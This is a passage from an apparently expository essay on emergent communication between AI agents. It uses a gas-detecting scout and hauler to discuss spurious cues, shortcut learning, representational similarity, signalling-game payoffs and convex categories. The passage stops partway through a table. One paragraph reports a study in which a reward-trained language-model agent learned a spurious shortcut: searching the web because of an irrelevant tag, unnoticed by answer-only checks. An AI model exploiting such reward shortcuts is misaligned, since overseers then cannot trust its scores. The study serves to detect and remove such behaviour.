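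Engineers who build fire detectors face the same trade-off. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set thresholds so that two small image detectors would raise the alarm for at least 95 per cent of pictures containing fire or smoke. Most false alarms came from things that resemble fire or smoke, including a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. The detectors met the target overall, but they caught more than 99 per cent of the pictures with both fire and smoke and only 91.8 and 91.4 per cent of those with smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors did worst on the pictures that matter most for early warning. Our scout could likewise have a 95 per cent record overall and a poor one with thin gas.

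### When the haze comes from dust

So far the scout's errors have been random, but a proxy cue produces systematic errors that don't show up in training. Suppose the scout learned to send A when it saw the yellow haze, which in training appeared exactly when there was gas. During training it sends A in every tunnel with gas and B in every clear one, so it scores perfectly and its label carries the full 0.469 bits about gas.

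In another mine, the same pair faces colourless gas, and the haze is dust that drifts into a tenth of the tunnels, whether or not they hold gas. A tunnel labelled A is no more likely than any other to hold gas, so both entries in the content of A are log₂ 1 = 0, and the label carries 0 bits about gas. The scout misses nine gas tunnels in ten because only a tenth of them are hazy.

The link might be weaker in other mines. Suppose gas always makes a haze, and dust also makes one in half of the tunnels without gas. Suppose also that 10 per cent of tunnels have gas, G = 1, L = 20, and the hauler still stays out on A. The three cases then compare as follows.

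| Conditions | Tunnels labelled A that hold gas | Information about gas | Average earnings | Agreement between scouts who follow the haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: haze only with gas | 100% | 0.469 bits | 0.90 | 100% |
| Gas always makes haze, and so does dust | 18% | 0.093 bits | 0.45 | 100% |
| Colourless gas, haze from dust | 10% | 0 bits | −0.99 | 100% |

Agreement is the same in every row because all the scouts see the same haze and respond to it alike. The hauler also keeps responding to A as before, even in the last mine, where the pair would have done better to keep the hauler at home.

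We can set out the reason why training cannot expose the problem as an argument:

1. In every training round, gas is present exactly when haze is present.
2. A scout that sends A for gas and a scout that sends A for haze therefore send the same letter in every round.
3. The reward depends on the tunnel and on what the hauler does, and the hauler's only evidence is the letter. With the same hauler, both scouts earn the same reward in every round.
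4. So neither the reward nor any record of states and letters from training can settle which of the two the label tracks.

More training of the same kind would not help, since each new round has the same defect. Calculating the mutual information between label and gas from training rounds doesn't help either, because the result is 0.469 bits for both scouts.

The argument leaves open whether the scout learned the haze, which depends on how the scout learns. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, make the general point that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

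There is some reason to expect agents to learn the easier cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error. The true signal is an exclusive-or, which depends on how two features combine. The analysis shows that a simpler, misleading feature competes with this signal during training and eventually suppresses it. The model is deliberately basic, but a scout that could detect the colour of the air more easily than its chemistry would be in a similar position.

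### Shortcuts in trained networks

Shortcut learning is when a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what the task is about. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how shortcut learning depends on the reliability of the misleading cue. They assigned a texture to each digit and varied how often the images of handwritten digits had the matching texture. Then they trained a simple classifier to name the digit from each of ten fixed encodings of the image, which ranged from raw pixels to the outputs of large pre-trained networks.

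Their test images included some in which texture and digit matched as often as in training and others in which the two always conflicted. The bit values in the table come from their formula for the mutual information between texture and digit.

| Texture matches digit in training | Texture's information about the digit | Correct, same match rate | Correct, texture in conflict | Named the texture's digit, in conflict |
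|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

The classifiers with the best ordinary scores were the worst at recognising digits. When texture and digit conflicted, those in the last row scored far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because they almost always named the digit that went with the texture. Accuracy on these conflicting cases fell most steeply as the share of training cases with matching texture and digit rose from 75 to 100 per cent, so even a minority of mismatched training cases preserved much of the ability to recognise the digit.

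Blurring the cue worked far less well than breaking its link with the target. When Park and colleagues degraded the training images but let the texture match the target every time, the classifiers got only 3.8 per cent right on images where the two conflicted. The result was similar with textures laid over small photographs. Two classifiers built on the same encoder scored 89.4 and 89.1 per cent on photographs like those they had trained on. When texture and target conflicted, the classifier trained with textures that matched half the time scored 72.5 per cent, and the one trained on degraded images with textures that always matched scored 3.7 per cent.

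In those tests the encoders were fixed and only the final classifier learned. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on the photographs, at first with textures that matched the class only by chance. When the texture and the photograph then indicated different classes, these networks named the texture's class in 6.8 per cent of cases. After one further pass through training data in which the texture reliably indicated the class, they did so in 82.7 per cent of cases, and after 48 passes in every case. By analogy, a scout that had learned to tell gas from haze might lose the distinction if it went on learning in a mine where the two always occurred together. However, the textures are artificial, and the networks were classifying pictures, not signalling to a partner.

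Agents trained by reward can also learn shortcuts for choosing actions. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In one version, every factual question began with a tag that resembled an entry in a web index but had no bearing on whether a search was needed. When Yang and colleagues put the tag in front of school mathematics problems, the agent's rate of web searches rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent. The agent could ignore a useless search and still answer correctly, so its accuracy hardly changed (84.4 per cent without the tag and 83.0 with it), and checking only the answers would have missed the shortcut.

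The effect appeared only in some cases. Putting code-like tags on the mathematics problems in training did not lead the agent to run code on factual questions from the same source as its training set. The agent had made little progress on the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues found shortcuts only for the tool that it had learned to use well. When they put the code-like tags on the factual questions instead, the tags raised searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the wording of the tag mattered too. They removed the shortcut by having another language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary and penalising unnecessary uses. These judgments supplied evidence about the task that the original reward had left out.

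### Every detector uses cues

A defender of the haze label could reply that no detector responds to a danger directly. A smoke alarm responds to particles in its chamber, and the scout has only its sensor readings. If relying on a cue disqualified a label, no label would track anything.

The reply is right about detectors, but a cue is useful only where it stays linked to the hazard. If gas makes the haze, adding gas to a tunnel adds haze and changes the label. The haze is then part of how the label tracks gas, much as the expanding liquid is part of how a thermometer tracks temperature. Dust makes such a label less informative but not worthless. The figure in the middle row of the table of mines is 18 per cent, still well above the threshold of 1/21.

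The cue and the hazard may instead share a common cause. Suppose blasting releases both gas and yellow dust. The haze then predicts gas wherever blasting is the only source of either, and a hauler there does no worse by relying on it. But the label doesn't track the gas, because it wouldn't change if gas seeped in from elsewhere. In a natural example from Bell and Wang, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but one could predict tides fairly well from moonlight because the connection is stable.

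Their medical example lacks that stability. A network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, which helped the network predict how common pneumonia was at each, but the token's position has no reliable link to disease at other hospitals.

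*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces misleading correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds tend to appear against water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on the pictures of one kind of bird. The link between haze and gas could have either origin. If the gas in one coalfield happens to be hazy, the label may work throughout that coalfield but fail in the next. If the trainers released coloured smoke with the gas to see where it went, the haze will no longer accompany the gas after training.

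Bell and Wang found that researchers object to a correlation for several reasons, including that it fails on new data and that a human wouldn't use it. For a hazard label, failure on new data matters much more. A scout might detect gas from a faint change in the echo of its own motors. No miner would use that cue, but it would be fine as long as gas still changed the echo in the tunnels where the hauler works.

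## Agreement without tracking: what image games showed

When gas and haze always occur together in training, the rewards can't show which of them a scout's label follows. We might learn more by looking inside the agents. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) did this in *How agents see things*, using pairs of small neural networks that had learned to communicate about photographs. In successful pairs, the two networks organised the photographs in almost the same way, but that organisation was only loosely related to the input. They could even communicate about random noise. The networks were simple by later standards, but the experiment is still useful because it measured the agents' agreement with each other separately from their fidelity to the input.

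### The game with photographs

The early experiment described above, in which a sender uses one symbol to point out one of two photographs, comes from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016). The researchers chose 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, from 20 broader categories, and collected 100 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. The two photographs in a round always showed different concepts. The agents received each photograph as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in one version), produced by a network already trained to recognise objects. The sender always received the target's list first.

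After training, the pairs chose correctly in 99 to 100 per cent of test rounds. To find out what the symbols stood for, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They measured purity, the share of concepts belonging to the most common category in their group. One sender design used 38 of the 100 available symbols and reached a purity of 41 per cent, compared with 18 per cent by chance. Another design used only two symbols, which seemed to separate living things from non-living ones.

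The success rates show that "living" and "non-living" can't be the full meaning of those two symbols. If the symbol depended only on the target, both photographs would have the same symbol in at least about half of the rounds, and the receiver would have to guess. That would limit success to about 75 per cent, but these pairs reached 99 per cent. The symbol must have depended on how the target differed from the other photograph, as a symbol for "the brighter one" would. By the same reasoning, the limit for ten symbols is about 95 per cent, and pairs with that many scored 100 per cent.

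This kind of comparison would make a poor warning. A scout that had learned to mark the hazier of two tunnels would mark one when both were safe and leave one unmarked when both held gas.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a version in which the agents saw different photographs of the same two concepts. The sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so details of a particular picture would no longer help. With 100 symbols, purity rose from 41 to 45 per cent, but the purity expected by chance rose more, so the margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 points. With ten symbols, the margin grew from 17 to 19 points. This is weak evidence that using different photographs tied the symbols more closely to kinds of object.

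### Comparing what two networks make of the same pictures

Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt both games and trained 100 pairs of agents on each. The pairs differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values. The researchers compared the agents using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience.

Each agent turns a photograph into an internal vector. Comparing the two agents' vectors number by number would be pointless, because the fifth number in one may have nothing to do with the fifth number in the other. The method therefore compares which photographs each agent treats as alike:

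1. Give both agents the same photographs and record the vector that each produces for each photograph.
2. For each agent, calculate how similar its vectors are for every pair of photographs.
3. Rank the pairs from least to most similar, separately for each agent.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means that the agents rank the pairs identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

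Applying the same steps to the input vectors gives a score for each agent's fidelity to the input.

| Pair of photographs | Similarity in the input | Similarity for the sender | Similarity for the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 and dog 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dog 1 and car | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dog 2 and car | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The sender and the receiver rank the three pairs identically, so they score 1 with each other. The order in the input is the reverse, so each agent scores −1 with the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni did this calculation with 4,610 photographs, or about 10.6 million pairs. They counted two agents as successful if they earned at least 80 per cent of the possible reward.

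| Game and result | Pairs of agents | Sender with receiver | Sender with input | Receiver with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, unsuccessful | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, unsuccessful | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the game with the same photographs, the few pairs that failed had stayed closer to the input than the pairs that succeeded. In the best pair, the sender first matched the similarities among the inputs more closely, then less closely as communication improved.

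This drift made photographs of the same concept less alike inside the agents. In the input, two such photographs were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair, compared with 0.57 in the sender. The similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against a harmless explanation, that the agents stopped distinguishing between dogs because they never had to tell one from another. That would have made photographs of the same concept more alike.

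The effect was weaker when the agents saw different photographs. Similarity within a concept fell only to 1.07, and similarity within broader classes, such as mammals or furniture, rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

### Success on noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers. They tested the best pair from each game on 10,000 rounds of each kind, without further training. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

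| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The pair trained on different photographs did better on noise than on its own game. Bouchacourt and Baroni took the results to suggest that the agents "haven't extracted any concept-level information".

The noise test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Noise contains no dogs or chairs, so the agents must have used something else to communicate about it. This shows that they didn't need concepts to succeed, but not whether they used concepts when the images showed real objects. A person who can tell two patches of television static apart may also recognise dogs.

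The scores on different photographs are evidence against the claim that the agents had no concepts at all. In that test the two agents saw different photographs of the same concepts, so details of one particular picture couldn't help them. They still scored 83 per cent, and even the pair trained on identical photographs scored 72. Simple features that many pictures of a concept share, such as the green of avocados, might explain part of this. The sender's internal representations of photographs of the same concept also remained more alike than average. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the agents kept less information about concepts than the input offered and could communicate without it.

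An agreement of 0.98 shows that two agents can organise the world almost identically without staying close to the input. But a score of 0.33 with the input wouldn't show that a label failed to track a particular hazard. A scout that registered gas perfectly but ignored the tunnel's width, dampness and temperature would also score low against its full sensor readings. The fall in similarity within concepts is more informative because it concerns the property in question, but it describes the sender's internal vectors, and the receiver gets only the symbol.

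In a final test, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and the other item in 1,000 pairs of noise inputs. The sender's most likely symbol changed in over 99 per cent of them. They took this as evidence that the sender compared the two inputs instead of describing the target. But a sender that described each input separately would also change its symbol whenever the two descriptions differed. If it used 100 symbols equally often, that would happen in 99 per cent of pairs, so the swap test barely distinguishes the two explanations. Pairs of agents also succeeded with only two or ten symbols, which is stronger evidence of comparison. A more direct test would keep the target and change the other item, since a sender that described only the target would then keep the same symbol.

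### Why the game rewards such codes

The agents had no reason to give similar pictures the same symbol. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, made this point precisely. They call a code semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than inputs drawn at random:

average of ‖x₁ − x₂‖² over pairs with the same message < average of ‖x₁ − x₂‖² over all pairs

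Here ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between two inputs. The condition holds exactly when the average variance among inputs that share a message is smaller than the variance of all the inputs.

Ben Zion and colleagues compared two tasks. In discrimination, the receiver picks the target from several candidates, as in the photograph game. In reconstruction, it must produce a copy of the target from the message alone, and the loss is the squared distance between the copy and the original. They assume the receiver can learn any response to the messages and at least one consistent code is available to the sender. They prove that every optimal code for reconstruction is consistent, but an optimal code for discrimination may not be.

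In a reconstruction game, the receiver does best by answering each message with the average of all the inputs that share it. The remaining error is the variance among those inputs, so minimising it groups similar inputs under the same message. In a discrimination game with two candidates, the receiver has to guess only when both candidates have the same message. The loss therefore depends on the sum of P(m)² over all messages m, where P(m) is how often the sender uses m. This sum is smallest when the sender uses all messages equally often, regardless of which inputs share a message.

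Their proof uses an example in which the inputs are the whole numbers from −6 to 6, excluding 0, and all are equally likely. The sender has six messages, so each must cover two numbers. We can compare two codes, one that pairs each number with its negative and one that pairs neighbours, such as 1 with 2 and −1 with −2. The variance of the inputs is 15.17.

| Code | Correct choice between two candidates | Variance within a message | Semantically consistent? |
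|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites (6 with −6) | 91.7% | 15.17 | No |
| Neighbours (5 with 6) | 91.7% | 0.25 | Yes |

Both codes are optimal for discrimination, but the first is useless for reconstruction, because the best copy of every input is 0.

A consistent code does not necessarily track hazards, and an inconsistent one may track them perfectly. Suppose the numbers are deviations from normal air pressure, and any large deviation is dangerous. The code that pairs opposites then gives the exact size of the deviation, so it would make an excellent warning. The definition counts it as inconsistent only because 6 and −6 are far apart as numbers. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that they assume distance between inputs reflects difference in meaning.

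Reconstruction can also favour the wrong label. Suppose a scout reads brightness, either 0 or 10, and gas, either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The scout has only two messages. Using them to report brightness gives an average squared error of 0.25, while using them to report gas gives an error of 25. The optimal code therefore reports brightness and carries no information about gas, even though it is semantically consistent. A code for large camera images could omit a small but deadly detail for the same reason.

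In practice, discrimination didn't produce completely arbitrary codes. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and measured the variance among pictures that shared a message. Compared with shuffling the same messages among the pictures, this variance was 48 per cent lower for agents trained on reconstruction and 18 per cent lower for those trained on discrimination. With handwritten digits, the reductions were 64 and 31 per cent. On the shapes, however, the discrimination agents picked the right picture out of 41 in 62 per cent of cases and the reconstruction agents in only 32 per cent, so choosing a code by its game score would have meant choosing the less consistent one.

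The choice of wrong candidates also matters. If they never come from the target's class, the game favours messages that each apply to only one class. If they always come from the target's class, the sender does better by using different messages for members of that class. A scout that only practised telling gas-filled tunnels from one another would have no reason to develop a shared label for gas.

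### Codes between an encoder and a decoder

These results also apply to codes inside a single AI system. Many networks contain an encoder, which compresses an input into a code, and a decoder, which uses that code. *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (2018) notes that its two-agent experiment could equally be read as one network learning to represent scenes. The reconstruction game is a discrete version of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a small code.

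Ben Zion and colleagues show that training the two sides of this game in turn amounts to k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups:

1. With the decoder fixed, the encoder gives each input the message whose reconstruction is closest to it.
2. With the encoder fixed, the decoder moves the reconstruction for each message to the average of the inputs that now share it.

The shared codebook of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, similarly replaces each segment of a vector with the nearest entry. But those segments come from inside the network, and the main task influences what they contain. Two states of the world may produce nearby segments because they are alike or because the task does not require distinguishing them. An entry that covers a tight cluster of segments could therefore still include both gas and dust.

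Agreement between an encoder and its decoder is weak evidence of grounding because training adjusts them to fit each other. Sharing parts between them may weaken it further. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained sender-receiver pairs to pick one photograph out of 128. The pairs could also pick out the right noise image, in 43.4 per cent of cases when sender and receiver had separate visual networks and in 84.7 per cent when they shared one. Guessing would give 0.8 per cent.

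### Attempts to make low-level detail useless

One way to keep agents from relying on details of particular pictures is to make those details unreliable. Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, rotated the sender's picture or added noise to it, while the receiver saw the original among 127 others. They wanted to discourage hashing, in which a message identifies one picture without describing what is in it.

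They counted how many of the receiver's five best guesses were pictures of the target's class. They say a code that fully captures the kind of object would score 5, and pure hashing about 1. A fairer minimum is 1.4, because the pictures come from ten equally common classes, so the four guesses besides the target itself would include an average of 0.4 pictures of the right class by chance.

Agents that learned to see from scratch scored 1.53 in the ordinary game and 1.60 with rotated pictures. When the sender also had to predict how its picture had been rotated, the score rose to 2.05, but the receiver found the right picture in only 69 per cent of rounds, down from 89 per cent in the ordinary game. Agents that started with a network that already recognised objects scored 1.84 in the ordinary game. Mihai and Hare trained one model for each setting, so small differences between the scores may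 be due to chance.

Dessì and colleagues had more success with 1.3 million photographs and up to 2,048 symbols. In some games, the sender and the receiver each saw a differently cropped, recoloured and blurred version of the target. They measured how well the symbols matched the photographs' labelled categories, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on mutual information.

| Views in training | Visual networks | Success on new photographs | Success on new categories | Success on noise | Match with categories |
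|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% | No better than chance |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

When the views were altered, the agents no longer succeeded on noise and their codes matched the categories better, but they scored lower in the game. The least interpretable code had the highest score on photographs. Dessì and colleagues also measured how closely senders and receivers agreed on which pictures were alike. The correlation was at least 0.96 in every setup, so measuring agreement would not have shown which codes were hard to interpret.

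Dessì and colleagues point out that a code can fail on noise and still not match human categories. Their agents' most common symbols included ones for birds on branches, dogs indoors and objects that glow in the dark. These symbols mix things with their surroundings. Dessì and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could use emergent symbols to tell each other about dangerous objects, but a symbol for dogs indoors would be little help with a dog on the road.

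Lazaridou and colleagues had tried a more direct remedy. Their sender alternated between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of 100 kinds of object. Purity rose to 70 per cent, and when people saw the sender's word and two new pictures, they chose the right picture 68 per cent of the time. But the sender used "dolphin" for a picture of open sea with no dolphin in it, and people still understood which picture the word referred to. If the word were a warning, using it this loosely could cause a false alarm.

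### Agents with different senses

Agents that see identical pictures can base their labels on any detail in them, including the haze. Agents with different sensors share fewer such details. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) describes experiments in which each robot perceives a scene through its own sensors and cannot access the other's internal states. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues continued this line of work in 2024 with populations of agents whose words are grounded in continuous data.

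Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, gave the sender a sound, such as a dog barking, and the receiver a set of pictures. The sender described the sound with a string of ones and zeros, and the receiver could reply before choosing a picture. With strings of ten digits, these pairs chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for pairs where both agents heard sounds. With five digits, the figures were 70 and 87 per cent. Pitzer and Mihai conclude that agents with different senses need longer messages. However, the sound-only pairs did better with five digits than with ten or thirty, so the gap at five may be partly due to chance.

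The messages also varied with pitch, even among sounds of the same class. The receiver needed only the class, so this extra information about the sender's sensor input had no use in the game. An observer might mistake such variation for a distinction between two kinds of danger.

Pitzer and Mihai then paired a sender from a sound-and-picture team with a receiver from a sound-only team. Success fell to 9.2 per cent, which is no better than guessing. It rose to 53.3 per cent after two more rounds of training and 84.2 per cent after 100, while success with the original partner dropped from 82.5 to 71.2 per cent. The sender's messages depended on the sounds just as much immediately after the swap as before it, but the new receiver didn't know the code. A label can therefore track the world even when the agents don't agree on what it means.

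Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, did without a shared reward. Two agents look at differently cropped versions of a photograph, each through its own fixed visual network. The speaker proposes a caption of up to five arbitrary symbols, and the listener compares it with a caption of its own. It accepts the proposal with a probability of

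min(1, fit of the proposed caption / fit of its own caption)

where "fit" is how probable the caption makes the listener's own visual features. The listener then learns from the winning caption, and the agents swap roles.

Ochiai and colleagues measured agreement by applying representational similarity analysis to the two agents' captions. They also used one agent's captions to predict the other's visual features, and measured how much of the variation the captions predicted beyond chance. Finally, they measured how often a caption led the other agent to the right picture out of ten.

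| Visual networks | Rule for accepting captions | Agreement between captions | Visual variation predicted | Right picture out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | By fit | 0.94 | 0.31 | 75.5% |
| Related | By fit | 0.87 | 0.29 | 62.0% |
| Very different | By fit | 0.67 | 0.12 | 35.5% |
| Related | Accept everything | 0.77 | 0.04 | 15.8% |
| Related | Accept nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 9.8% |

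Agents that accepted every proposal agreed more than agents with very different visual networks, but their captions carried much less information about the pictures. Their vocabulary shrank to 3.5 captions on average, compared with about 91 for agents with the same networks whose listeners judged proposals by fit. Ochiai and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and agreement varied widely between the accept-everything runs. Even so, the captions from those runs predicted no more about the pictures than the captions of agents that never accepted a proposal.

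Judging by fit works less well when the agents' senses differ greatly. The pair with very different networks shared fewer and vaguer captions, which followed one agent's view of the pictures more closely than the other's. A listener can also check only what its own sensors detect. If the hauler can't detect gas, a false gas warning will fit its readings as well as a true one.

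## Category boundaries: do labels follow the kinds of danger or the payoffs of acting?

Agents in the photograph games could group pictures in many ways, but a hauler in a tunnel has less freedom because its earnings depend on what it does there. It earns less whenever one label covers tunnels that call for different actions. Payoffs therefore help determine which tunnels share a warning, and those groups may not match the kinds of danger.

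### When near misses count

In the signalling games so far, an act was either right or wrong. Similarity-maximising games, or sim-max games, also reward acts that are nearly right. Jäger (2007) introduced them in *The evolution of convex categories* to explain a regularity in the meanings of simple adjectives. The states are points in a space, such as a temperature scale or a map of colours, and the sender has only a few signals for them. Both players get less reward the further the act is from the one that suits the state exactly. O'Connor (2014) gives the example of apples in several shades of red in *Evolving Perceptual Categories*. We can call them all "ripe" because biting into any of them is worthwhile, even if some are riper than we would like.

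Suppose the gas concentration in a tunnel can be anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and the hauler has to set a fan to match it. The pair loses the square of the difference between the fan setting and the concentration. The scout has two letters, so it sends A up to some boundary K and B above it. The best setting for each letter is the middle of its range:

setting for A = K / 2

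setting for B = (K + 100) / 2

The scout, in turn, does best by sending the letter whose setting is closer to the actual concentration. The boundary must therefore lie halfway between the two settings:

K = ½ × [K / 2 + (K + 100) / 2] = K / 2 + 25

The only solution is K = 50, with fan settings of 25 and 75. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) works through the same case on a scale from 0 to 1.

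A pair that started with the boundary at 20 would have reason to move it. The hauler's best settings would be 10 and 60, so the scout would do better with a boundary at 35. The hauler would then change its settings to 17.5 and 67.5, and the scout would move the boundary to 42.5. As further changes moved the boundary towards 50, the average loss would fall from 433 towards 208.

### Voronoi categories and their stability

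The two fan settings serve as prototypes, and each concentration gets the letter of the nearest one. Mathematicians call a division of this kind a Voronoi tessellation and its regions Voronoi cells. The rule works in any number of dimensions, and the cells are always convex if we measure distance in a straight line. A category is convex if everything between two of its members also belongs to it. Jäger and colleagues explain why the cells have this property:

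1. For any two prototypes x and y, the points closer to x than to y all lie on one side of a straight boundary.
2. The points on one side of a straight boundary form a convex region.
3. The cell around x is the overlap of such regions, one for each of the other prototypes.
4. The overlap of convex regions is itself convex.

On the gas scale, this means that each letter covers one unbroken range.

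Jäger found that, under the replicator dynamics, the asymptotically stable arrangements (those a population returns to after a small disturbance) are the ones in which the sender's categories are Voronoi cells around the receiver's responses. O'Connor adds that the receiver must also respond as well as it can to the sender's categories, which rules out some of these arrangements.

She also reports exceptions that Elliott Wagner found. In some sim-max games, certain arrangements that are not Voronoi tessellations are stable in a weaker sense. A population that starts near one stays near it but may not return to it exactly. Wagner's results indicate that these arrangements are less likely to evolve when there are many states, so they should matter more for a short list of hazards than for a finely graded scale.

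Stable, convex categories can still leave out a hazard. Suppose the scout can see both gas, from 0 to 100, and water, from 0 to 90, with all combinations equally likely. The hauler sets a fan and a pump, and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. If the scout uses the two letters to report whether gas is above 50, the average loss is 883. If it uses them to report whether water is above 45, the average loss is 1,002. Jäger and colleagues show that both ways of halving a rectangle of equally likely states are stable if the longer side is less than about 1.22 times the shorter, as it is here. A population that settled on reporting water would therefore tend to keep doing so, even though its letters would carry no information about gas and a better code existed.

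Category boundaries also depend on how probable each state is. In simulations, Jäger and colleagues found that languages divide common states finely and use one word for large regions of rare ones. If 90 per cent of gas readings were spread evenly between 0 and 20, and the rest evenly between 20 and 100, the boundary in the fan game would fall from 50 to about 40, and the upper category would cover more than half the scale, including the highest concentrations.

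### When harm starts at a threshold

The boundary at 50 depends on a loss that grows smoothly with the error. Now suppose gas is harmless below 20 and equally harmful at every concentration above 20. The hauler has no fan and can only enter or stay out. Entering earns G = 1 below 20 and loses L = 20 above it, while staying out earns 0. All concentrations are again equally likely. The table shows the hauler's average earnings if it enters on the lower letter and stays out on the upper one.

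| Boundary between the letters | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.20 |
| 21 | 0.00 |
| 50 | −5.80 |

The best boundary is now 20, although the physical scale and the probabilities have not changed. With the boundary at 50, the letters would still carry information about gas, but they would be useless to the hauler, which would do better to stay out of every tunnel. Setting the boundary at 10 loses half the possible gain, while setting it one point too high loses all of it. A scout with an imprecise sensor should therefore start warning well below 20.

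Some payoffs favour a category that isn't convex. Suppose the scout measures oxygen on a scale from 0 to 100, and the hauler is safe only between 40 and 60, since too little oxygen suffocates it and too much feeds fires. The best use of two letters is B for 40 to 60 and A for everything else, so A covers both ends of the scale but not the middle. The code for air pressure in the previous section also grouped opposite extremes, using one message for 6 and −6.

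Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, prove that a category system can be efficient without being convex. They measure efficiency with the information bottleneck, which balances the complexity of a vocabulary against its accuracy. An optimal system makes the following quantity as small as possible:

I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

The first term is the mutual information between the speaker's beliefs and its words, which measures complexity. The second is the information the words carry about the actual state, which measures accuracy. β sets how much accuracy counts. In their everyday example, someone tells a friend either to go "straight", meaning forwards or backwards, or to "turn", meaning left or right. Neither category is convex, because each joins opposite directions, but the pair can still be optimal.

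Convexity doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 perfectly convex ways of dividing up colours and found that many were highly inefficient. They also found that colour terms from 110 languages were mostly convex, but so were artificial versions made by shifting every category around the range of hues. So an observer who finds that a warning covers one unbroken range of readings learns little about whether it is the right range.

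### O'Connor's argument

In sim-max games it is natural to think of distance as physical similarity, and the stability results then seem to show that agents will put similar things together. O'Connor argues that this is a mistake. She is writing about perception, and she treats the sender and receiver as stages within one organism, between sensory input and behaviour. Her reasoning applies equally to separate agents:

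1. Evolution makes strategies more common when they pay better, and learning by reward does the same.
2. In a sim-max game, the payoff depends only on the state and the act. We can describe the whole game as a list of states, a list of acts and a payoff for each combination, without mentioning distance.
3. If every act earns the same in two states, those states therefore occupy the same point in the game, however different they are physically.
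4. So we should expect labels to group states in which the same act works.
5. Whether those states also form one natural kind depends on how payoffs are related to the structure of the world, which the game leaves open.

By this reasoning, all harmful gas concentrations above 20 are equivalent for a hauler that can only enter or stay out, and so are dangerously low and dangerously high oxygen levels. O'Connor concedes that this may look obvious from a strategic point of view, but points out that many people who study perception don't accept it.

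The first premise leaves out the tendency of trained networks to respond alike to similar inputs, as in the discrimination games of Ben Zion and colleagues. This tendency shapes their categories along with payoffs. O'Connor's argument identifies the distinctions that rewards will sustain, but an agent may also make distinctions that earn it nothing, and these may follow physical similarity.

### One label for gas and flooding

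Suppose 85 per cent of tunnels are clear, 10 per cent hold gas and 5 per cent are flooded. At first the hauler can only enter or stay out. Later it gets breathing apparatus, which makes gas harmless but does not help in flooded tunnels.

| | Clear | Gas | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauler enters | G | −L | −L |
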